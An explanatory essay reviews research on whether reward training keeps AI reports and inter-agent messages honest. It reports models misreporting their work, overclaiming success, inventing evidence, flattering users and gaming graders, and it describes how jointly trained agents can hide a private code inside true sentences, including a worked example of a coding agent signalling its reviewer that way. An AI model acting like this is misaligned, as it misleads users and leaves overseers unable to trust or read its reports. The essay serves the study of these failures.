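Training usually scores a coding agent by running tests on its program, and the agent writes its closing report after the program is finished. The report can't affect the tests, so the agent gets the same reward whether it writes "works" or "fails", and the reward's direct effect on that choice averages out to zero. Training on the code may still change the report indirectly, because the same network writes both.

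Developers could also check the report against the tests, but tests can only confirm one of the two verdicts. An input that makes a program fail proves that the program is buggy, while passing every test doesn't prove it correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards with this asymmetry. Their models had to label programs "correct" or "buggy". The label "correct" earned $b$ without any check, while "buggy" earned $r$ only with an input that really exposed the bug. If the model can find such an input with probability $p$, honesty about a buggy program earns $pr$ on average and bluffing earns $b$ for certain. Honesty therefore pays better only when

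$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of their models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

### Does real training follow the game?

Players in Lewis's game start with meaningless signals, but a language model already uses English when reward training begins. Under joint training, this partly protects the English meanings of words. If the agent alone swapped "works" and "fails", the reviewer would misread it and both would lose reward. It doesn't protect against changes that both models make together, or against swaps between words that the reviewer treats alike. So the relabeling argument doesn't imply that the models will stop using English meanings, but if they do, the reward won't restore those meanings.

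Training also moves in small steps and may stop well short of the best possible score. Emmons told Filan that the team had not analyzed how training would reach the policy in their theorem. Part of the result still applies, because the proof works for any two policies. If training raises the apparent score and lowers the true score, the trained model must show at least one of the two failures relative to the model it started from. The result does not cover the case developers hope for, in which both scores rise.

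The path training takes can even determine which behavior prevails. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on logic puzzles with a similar asymmetry, where bluffing initially brought about 5% more reward than an honest attempt. In four runs with a real checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The model had become better at producing proofs that the checker accepted, so honesty came to bring more reward than bluffing. In four control runs, honest attempts received a random reward with the same average value at the start, so improvement brought no extra reward, and honesty collapsed in all four. Comparing rewards at the start shows the main direction in which training pushes the model, but not always where the model ends up.

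Where honesty did collapse, information about the true state disappeared from the model's verdicts but remained in its internal activity. Before reward training began, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time in the collapsed models.

The person who reads a report is usually not the judge from training. That makes no difference if the policy outputs "works" in every state, since no reader can learn anything from that output. A code that two models developed together, like the reversed reporter's, misleads only readers who take it for ordinary English. The change of reader can also help, because a user who can't run any tests may still get trustworthy reports if the training judge scored reports against hidden tests.

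The indistinguishable-states argument treats each situation separately, but a model uses the same parameters in all of them, so training in one situation can change behavior in another, sometimes for the worse. When Bottman and Oblomkov set $pr/b$ to 3 to encourage honesty about buggy programs, their two code models also called more correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs labeled correctly fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

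Honesty learned in one setting can also carry over to another. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then correctly stated whether its answer had been true. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. Before the fine-tuning, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterward, it almost always admitted it, and when it had no such goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. It still completed its secret goals about as often as before.

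Li and colleagues trained on example answers instead of a reward. Their result shows that honesty can spread from checkable claims to very different ones, but it doesn't show that RLHF or RLVR will spread it. An unchecked claim may therefore stay informative, even though its reward does nothing to keep it honest.

Finished models differ in how they treat claims that are hard to check. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, flagged overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Two models with nearly equal overall scores had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%. General ability doesn't explain that gap, and the benchmark doesn't show whether any particular training choice caused it.

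## What happens to language when speaker and listener are trained together?

A coding agent and a reviewing model trained together both start out knowing English, but their shared reward doesn't require them to keep using it. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2017, first with small neural networks and recently with large language models. In most of these experiments, the agents' language drifted away from human usage.

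### Agents that haggled

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide up books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practiced with a reward equal to the value of the items they ended up with. When training updated both agents, they "developed their own language for negotiating", according to Facebook's *Deal or no deal*. One of them produced "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and went on repeating the last two words. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* explains that Facebook only reprogrammed the agents to use English and did not shut them down, contrary to press reports.

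The 2017 paper doesn't measure this drift, because the researchers avoided it. They kept the second agent fixed, and after every four reward updates they trained the learning agent once more on the human dialogues. Its sentences stayed mostly fluent. Its average score against the fixed partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3.

Some agents also used ordinary words in misleading ways. They feigned interest in worthless items so they could later concede them. A version that simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message sometimes opened with "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. In the human dialogues, words like "Deal" usually came at the end, so the agent had probably learned that using them made its partner more likely to accept.

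### A relay through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed an experiment to measure the drift. Agent A translates French into English, and agent B translates A's English into German. Each agent first learned its own task from translated talks. The two then trained together on photo captions. B learned to predict the correct German caption, and A's reward was the log probability that B gave to that caption. Each photo also had an English caption written by a person. Training never used this caption, so the researchers could compare A's English with it.

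The yardstick was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases match a human translation. Besides rewarding A for the German alone, Lee and colleagues tried adding two further terms to its reward:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(\text{English}) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{photo} \mid \text{English})$$

The second term is higher when a separate language model finds the message plausible as English. The third is higher when a model that matches photos to captions can connect the message to the right photo. The ranges in the table cover language models trained on four different collections of text:

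| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only B learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Photo term added | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Language-model term added | 21.63 to 25.05 | 26.88 to 27.67 |
| Both terms added | 23.65 to 26.24 | 27.82 to 28.08 |

When training rewarded only the German, the English score fell by more than half. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated five more times. B still translated it as an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. One pair came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

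This drift did little to improve the German. When only B learned, the German score rose by about 6 points, three quarters of the gain from joint training, and the English didn't change. The runs that kept the English closest to human usage also produced the best German, so the pair didn't need to abandon English to communicate better. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents had to search.

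The language-model term keeps sentences fluent but doesn't constrain what they are about. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion". Without constraints, the agents might send "floopy globber". With only the language-model term, they might send "democracy is a political system", which is good English and would work if B had learned to translate it as a sentence about elephants.

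The trained agents showed a milder form of this. With the language-model term, agent A recovered 72% of the determiners (words such as "the") in the human English, up from 57%, but only 39% of the nouns, up from 38%. Adding the photo term raised noun recovery to 43%. Similarly, a coding agent's statement that a program works is good English whether or not it is true, so rewarding plausible English won't make the statement accurate.

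### A picture game and three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes. Only the speaker is told which one is the target, and it sends a sentence to help the listener pick it. Both get a reward if the listener picks correctly and a penalty if not.

Most of the speakers started as captioners, networks that had learned from human captions to describe a single picture. They then trained with a listener that was learning too. Afterward, people took the listener's place and made 400 guesses for each speaker. These are the success rates on pairs of similar pictures, where guessing at random gives 0.50. The last column is for speakers that trained with a fixed listener instead:

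| Speaker | With its trained partner | With people | With people, after training with a fixed listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| No English, reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 | |
| Captioner, no reward | 0.77 | 0.78 | |
| Captioner, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 | |
| Captioner, then reward with a KL term | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reward and captioning together, captioning weighted 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Reward and captioning together, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.69 | |
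| Selects from a frozen captioner's sentences | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Same, favoring sentences the captioner finds likely | 0.91 | 0.78 | |
| Selects sentences by predicting the listener's choice | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The speaker that never learned English did best with its partner, while people could only guess what it meant. For the others, Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift:

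- Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. They measure it by the log probability that an ordinary language model gives to the messages. The captioner averaged −8.6. After reward training without a KL term it averaged −442, with messages such as "it is camping camping", and so on.
- Semantic drift means that the words no longer fit the picture in their ordinary sense. One speaker used "tree" for the ground and produced "the tent is in the tree". The measure is the log probability of the message under a model that also sees the picture.
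- Pragmatic drift means that people interpret a message differently from how the speaker expects. The measure is the trained partner's success rate minus people's.

The last measure probably misses some drift. When the speaker sent a random human caption, people succeeded 81% of the time and the trained listener 74%. People are better at ordinary English than this listener, so the trained agents could share some private meanings even if the gap were zero.

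The KL term, with the original captioner as reference model, nearly eliminated the structural drift. It also raised people's success from 0.62 to 0.69, a difference of about two standard errors. That was still below the 0.78 that people achieved with the captioner before any reward training, even though training with the KL term made the captioner slightly better with its partner.

The fixed listener had learned beforehand from human captions that distinguished the two pictures. Training with it helped three of the four speakers that used it but didn't remove the gap. One speaker succeeded 93% of the time with the fixed listener and 86% with people, so part of what it had learned worked only on that listener.

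### Can a private code hide in true sentences?

A reader can at least tell that something is wrong when English is garbled. Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds by limiting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, up to five for each. Every sentence it could send was fluent and true of the picture, so training could affect only which caption it picked.

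The experiment had three versions. In the first, the networks that process the pictures stayed fixed for both agents. The trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. In the second, the speaker's picture network could also change, and the rates were 92% and 90%. In the third, both agents' picture networks could change, and the rates were 96% and 88%.

The fall from 92% to 88% is about two standard errors if each version had 400 guesses, so it isn't firm evidence that people understood less. The trained listener's improvement is clearer. The speaker and listener had found something in the choice of captions that people couldn't use.

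In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right picture. Lazaridou and colleagues didn't work out how, but they suggest the sentence might have come to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, or that the target picture is darker.

A code like this is easy to construct. Suppose both pictures show Mike wearing a hat next to a fire, so "Mike has a hat" and "Mike is by the fire" are true of both. If the speaker sends the first when the target is the darker picture and the second when it is the lighter one, its choice carries a full bit of information. A listener who knows the code always picks the right picture, but for a reader who relies on the conventional meaning, each sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

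A coding agent could do the same with a reviewer that learned alongside it. Suppose every program it submits compiles and has comments. It could write "The program compiles" when the program works and "The code has comments" when it doesn't. The reviewer would know which programs to send back. A user couldn't tell from the report whether the program works, and checking the reports for false statements wouldn't turn up any.

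### Which words drift?

Two later studies looked more closely at changes in word meaning. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out when a pair of agents will swap the meanings of two words. Let $p$ be the probability that the speaker uses the words as in English, and $q$ the probability that the listener interprets them that way. As the agents follow the reward,

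$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto q - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} \propto p - \frac{1}{2}$$

Each agent moves toward English only if the other is using it more than half the time. Adding the two equations shows that the pair settles on English if $p + q$ starts above 1, and on the reversed code if it starts below 1. A listener that is right 70% of the time will therefore give up English if its speaker is right only 20% of the time. If both agents start out knowing the words well, they keep English in this game.

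A task's rewards can also change how a listener interprets a particular word. Jacob and colleagues trained an instructor and an executor to play a strategy game. The instructor could choose only from 500 common instructions written by people, so grammar couldn't drift. After joint training for wins, the executor sometimes built spearmen when the instruction asked for swordsmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so the mistake helped it win. When one executor had to follow instructions from several instructors playing under different rules, the probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all unit names, fell from 2.98 to 1.98.

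Color names show a similar shift. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) taught small networks English color words from a game people had played. The speaker sees three colors and names one with a single word, and the listener has to pick it out. The speaker and listener networks then trained together to succeed at the game.

To measure drift, Zhang and colleagues averaged the colors that an agent called by a given name and compared the result with the human average for that name. The distance rose from 20 to 47 in the version they judged most humanlike overall. For scale, black and white are 100 apart in the color space they used. When the other two colors were similar, one agent changed its name for a greenish color from "olive" to "purple", and another changed it to "gray".

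Yet the vocabulary as a whole became more like a human one. The agents went from using about 13 color words to about 35, compared with 49 for people, and the typical precision of their words also moved closer to the human level. A vocabulary can therefore resemble a human one in its overall statistics while many of its words mean the wrong thing. Part of the rise in drift may come from rare names that the agents had barely learned and began to use only during joint training. That would fit Jacob and colleagues' finding that poorly learned words are the easiest to lose.

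### What does freezing the listener prevent?

A fixed listener can't learn that "punk" means "child", but it may understand a lot of text that isn't good English. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) had a small language model summarize a passage for a fixed question-answering model. The listener answered a question using only the summary, and the speaker was rewarded for how closely that answer matched the correct one.

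With no limit on length, the speaker increasingly copied the passage, and its summaries grew from about half the passage's length to more than 70% of it. With a penalty on length, it left out function words such as "the" and "of". It could do this because the listener did almost as well without them, as an earlier test on the original passages had shown. When the penalty depended instead on how improbable the text was according to the listener, the grammar stayed close to that of the original model.

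None of these versions improved the speaker's grammar. Training lasted only 240 steps and the model had only about 60 million parameters, so longer training might do better. The results still show that training with a fixed listener preserves the parts of language the listener needs to succeed, and this listener hardly needed function words.

Messages can get shorter without becoming harder for people to understand. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker based on Gemma-3-12B in repeated picture games with a listener model. For each picture, they sampled four descriptions and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that the listener understood. When the speaker then played with people, its messages became 41% shorter over the course of a game with photographs, while people's success rose by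 about 15%. Rewarding success alone made the messages 7% longer.

One likely reason people could follow these conventions, but not the one behind "Mike has a hat," is that they were there when these conventions formed. After each guess they saw the right answer, so they could learn what a shortened description referred to. In the earlier game, the agents had formed their code during training, and the researchers deliberately kept people from adapting to any one speaker.

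### What do current language models do?

Current models can stop communicating in English without any further training. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treat a fictional alien. One agent sees the symptoms and can act on them, while the other knows the treatments but can't see the patient. Every character they send uses up a second of treatment time. Between rounds, without losing treatment time, some pairs can discuss what went wrong and agree on better ways to communicate.

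With a limit of 2,000 characters, agents running on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 stayed in English. With 150 characters and a chance to talk between rounds, they invented compact codes over 15 rounds. Their messages had an average perplexity of 1,700, compared with 320 under the 2,000-character limit without discussion. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case the older GPT-2, predicts a text. High perplexity alone doesn't prove that people can't read a message, since ordinary abbreviations are also hard for GPT-2 to predict. But the codes had their own rules for combining parts, and agents could use them to send and understand new messages.

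The weaker open models Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B didn't develop codes, even with a tight budget and discussion, but they could learn an existing one by watching other agents use it. In Lee's relay, drift brought little benefit, whereas the agents that developed codes here needed them to save the patient in time. They also agreed on the codes in a separate discussion, so an overseer who could read it would have a much better chance of decoding the messages.

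Other language models have kept to English when trained together, but what they said was not always true. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned a version of *Among Us*, a game in which crewmates try to identify hidden impostors by talking to one another. The models went on producing coherent messages, even when the reward didn't score the messages directly. The crewmates sometimes lied, although their side wins by finding out the truth.

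Pairs of models may also settle on conventions that outsiders don't share. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that two models can form conventions with each other, as two people can, but that a model and a person don't. The speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained suggests that training can overcome this failure.

### How far do the small networks bear on current models?

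The early numbers are a poor guide to how much a current model would drift. Lee's translators each had a single recurrent layer with 256 units, and Lazaridou's captioners had a vocabulary of 2,685 words. Such networks learn English only weakly, and reward training can easily overwrite what they have learned. Current models have learned common words far better, so in the game of Jacob and colleagues they would fall well inside the region where English survives.

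But a shared reward doesn't favor English over other codes, whatever the size of the models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that communication between agents doesn't automatically stay readable when training optimizes how well they work together. This fits the early experiments, but it doesn't mean that drift is inevitable. The social deduction models stayed coherent, and Lee's agents did better when something held them to English.

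The test with true captions is probably the early result that matters most for current models, because it didn't depend on the speaker's English being weak. A more capable model has many more true sentences to choose from, and in *GlossoGen*, stronger models were better at agreeing on conventions. The code may also differ from one training run to the next. Sullivan and Koller found that copies of a model trained from different random seeds became less legible to one another even in reasoning text, where no listener is trained alongside the model.

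Standard RLHF and RLVR don't train a listener together with the policy, so these experiments are most relevant to teams of agents that learn from a shared result. None of the experiments trained two frontier models together and then tested whether people understood the messages. Such a test would need human listeners, because "Mike has a hat" would have passed checks of both fluency and truth.

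## Does training on approval make a model's statements less true?

Standard RLHF can make a model's statements less reliable, because a judge who can't tell a false statement from a true one may reward whichever sounds better. The model still writes ordinary English, since that is what the judge reads and there is no second agent that could learn a private code along with the model.

Some experiments on this question count a model's false statements, while others test whether people still notice them. Training can make one of these results worse without changing the other.

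### More convincing, but not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave small models two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a difficult algorithmic problem.

Both models first learned to imitate good solutions and were then trained to maximize reward. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from judgments of answers to similar questions, the other from people's general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they gave a reward of 1 when a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

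People then judged outputs from before and after the reward training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes each and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
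|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed in any of the three, but people became worse at telling which answers were true. With the general reward model, if evaluators had approved every correct answer, they would have been 2.1 times as likely to approve a correct answer as an incorrect one before training (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.467), and 1.4 times as likely afterward.

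The models invented evidence both before and after reward training. Before training, their arguments sometimes drifted into supporting the other answer, which exposed the problem. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the made-up quotations and statistics fit the chosen answer. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its error was easy to find.

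Carelessness by the evaluators doesn't explain the result. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), and most of them made more mistakes on the trained models' outputs.

### What the reward model couldn't see

The question-answering result has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, and that the policy saw only the first part of it. GPT-4o judged this shortened text insufficient to settle about 88% of the training questions, but the policy had to pick an answer anyway. When they repeated the original training, the policy ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time.

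They then reran the training with the general reward model and gave the full passage to both the policy and the judge. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near chance (50%). When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from providing the full passages.

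This is good evidence that training on a learned judge can make answers more accurate. It doesn't show how much the judge's access to the missing text mattered, because the policy got that text at the same time. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, so a model that is right 72% of the time might still be very persuasive when it is wrong.

Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the passage from the judge on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. That seems a fair way to study weak supervision, but it means the result doesn't apply to RLHF in general. The programming result is stronger, although the training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which may have affected the programs. Nobody has rerun that experiment with the full descriptions.

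For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for real correctness. Accuracy rose, and wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded them, and evaluators usually marked themselves unsure.

### Claims that stop depending on the facts

A shopping assistant gives a cleaner test, because the experimenter can decide what it knows. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used scenarios in which a customer wants a certain feature and can see only the products' prices. They told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. Then they recorded what it told the customer. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B mostly followed the facts. After RLHF aimed at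 the user's immediate satisfaction, it mostly gave good news:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say "it has the feature" about a product that had it as about one that lacked it. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. If the three cases (the assistant knows the product has the feature, knows it lacks it, or has no information) are equally common, its answers of yes, no or unclear carried 0.47 bits about what it knew before training began and 0.11 bits afterward, out of a possible 1.58. The statements themselves became less closely related to the facts, which Wen and colleagues did not find. False claims also increased somewhat more when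 the assistant had no information than when it knew the product lacked the feature.

Some of the harm came from true statements. Liang and colleagues use the term "paltering" for literally true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. They estimated that the harm to customers when a response contained paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, and overtook the harm from unverified claims. I put less weight on these labels than on the table above.

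 People often disagreed about which responses deserved them, while the table rests on facts that the experimenters had set.

### Can anyone read a model's belief?

The title of the paper comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to its truth. A liar's statements still depend on what the liar believes, only in reverse. To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues compare the model's belief in a statement, $p$, with its explicit claim, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

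$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average beliefs when the claim is "true" and when it is "false", $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, $q$ is the share of "true" claims, and $r$ is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a coding agent gives four programs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 of working. If it reports that only the first two work, the index is 0.01. If it says the third works too, the index is 0.34. If it reports that only the first and third work, its claims have little to do with its beliefs, and the index is 0.84. An agent that reversed every report would get the same index as the honest one, so Liang and colleagues also check the sign of the correlation. The correlation is undefined for an agent that always writes "works", although this is the clearest case of indifference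 to the truth.

After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still had a fairly good idea of the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

That conclusion depends on how Liang and colleagues measured belief. They asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability of the first token of its response as the measure. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu have argued that such systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues reply that their analysis needs only an "effective belief", meaning how the model internally represents reality.

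A multiple-choice answer is another output of the same trained network. It may reflect a bias toward one letter, like the one Chandna and colleagues found in Wen's starting model, which chose B in 88.5% of cases. RLHF could also change how the model answers such questions without changing what it otherwise treats as true.

Reading the network's internal activity avoids some of these problems, but the results are mixed. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models. The probe that Bottman and Oblomkov used on logic puzzles kept working after honesty had collapsed, but they had fitted it to the same kind of puzzle. A failed probe may mean that the model doesn't represent the truth, or just that the probe was fitted to the wrong pattern.

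### Training to win over an audience

Approval can also come from an audience that chooses between competing messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, each based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, read two messages and picked one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the winning messages. The table shows a second version, in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

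A separate model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the source material and flagged misstatements. The win rates are from contests against the untrained model, where 50% would mean no improvement:

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misstatements before | Misstatements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
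| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78.

The paper's headline numbers sound more dramatic than this. The best known, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training method or model with the misstatements from another.

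Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. If each rate is based on one message per test item, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024. Only Qwen's increase on social media is clearly larger than sampling error would produce. Llama's decrease on social media is about two standard errors, so it might be real, which would mean that training on approval doesn't always push toward falsehood.

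The training was also mild, with a single pass over the winning messages. The shopping assistant, whose false claims rose far more, had gone through full RLHF. That fits the idea that more optimization pressure leads to more false claims, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. The audience's preferences carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitches 56% of the time.

### Pleasing the user and pleasing the grader

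Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them to win their approval. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said this probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

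Chandna and colleagues think thumbs-up feedback from users is more dangerous than ratings from paid annotators. An annotator can have instructions to check the facts, while a user may press thumbs-up simply because they enjoyed the answer.

A model can also learn to please whatever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this more carefully in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned the copies on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and in the other, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

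A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, and it followed the grader even against the company's stated wishes. The released o3 had further training, so these rates don't describe it.

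### Do deployed agents oversell their work?

Reports from 2026 suggest that AI agents often misreport their work. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of coding agents' reports. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated success. Users needed 4.3 more turns on average to sort out such a problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described online. In 679 cases (10.3%), the agent misreported its own actions.

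*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 coding sessions. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 22.58% of the problems the paper identified, and Yang and colleagues note that this share has grown over time. The share could have grown without an increase in false reports if other problems became less common.

In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues set, agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents increased the number of files read, but agents whose reviews were still incomplete were no more honest about it.

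In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from first-hand use that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to skip the harder parts of large tasks and write up the result as complete, mostly where a program couldn't easily check the work. Greenblatt hadn't seen them tell clear, deliberate lies. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically answered at once that it had not. Greenblatt notes that this is one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, but it suggests that information about the skipped work was often available to the model when it wrote the report.

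None of this shows that reward training caused the overselling. Greenblatt suspects that it did, through poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. Smyth and colleagues consider that explanation, but also the possibility that the training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and overselling would appear only on longer, more tedious tasks.

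The most direct evidence for the first explanation comes from watching a model during training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model scored answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. As training went on, the answers increasingly included claims to satisfy the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the scoring model could still give them high scores. OpenAI has similarly attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

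Language-model judges can reject empty assurances. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed persuasive response, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons. Assurances seem to be more effective when they accompany plausible work.

### When does training make statements truer?

The judge's access to the facts explains much of the difference between these results. The shopping assistant's customers saw only prices, and El and Zou's audience chose between messages without seeing the source material. Where the reward depended on real correctness, accuracy rose and people were misled much less. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a version of their logic puzzles that rewarded the model only if a checker accepted its proof, whichever verdict the model gave. In that version, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5% throughout training.

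The rubric judge had the whole answer and could have detected that the derivation was missing, but access isn't enough if the judge doesn't use it. When the researchers regraded flagged answers, they required the judge to quote the text that met each requirement and removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

The policy, as well as the judge, needs access to the relevant information. A model that has seen only a tenth of a passage can't learn to answer questions about the rest, no matter how good the judge is. Unless training allows and rewards the answer "I don't know", it can only make the model better at arguing for its guesses.

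Most of what a deployed model writes will never be checked as it was in training, so it matters whether honesty learned in training carries over to unchecked statements. Sometimes honesty does spread beyond what was trained. After GPT-4.1 was trained to admit factual errors, it also admitted to secret goals. Bottman and Oblomkov found that honesty can also persist after the rewards that produced it are reduced. They first trained a model with large rewards for proven verdicts, then cut those rewards until bluffing earned slightly more. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When the same model was trained with the lower rewards from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

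Other results are less encouraging. To reduce o3's false claims, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. When the models hadn't opened every file, they still claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time, and in 93.6% of cases they either made that claim or failed to mention the gap. Nobody tested the same models without the change, so they might have done even worse without it. Still, rewarding models for admitting that a task is impossible doesn't seem to have made them much more likely to admit skipping part of a possible one.

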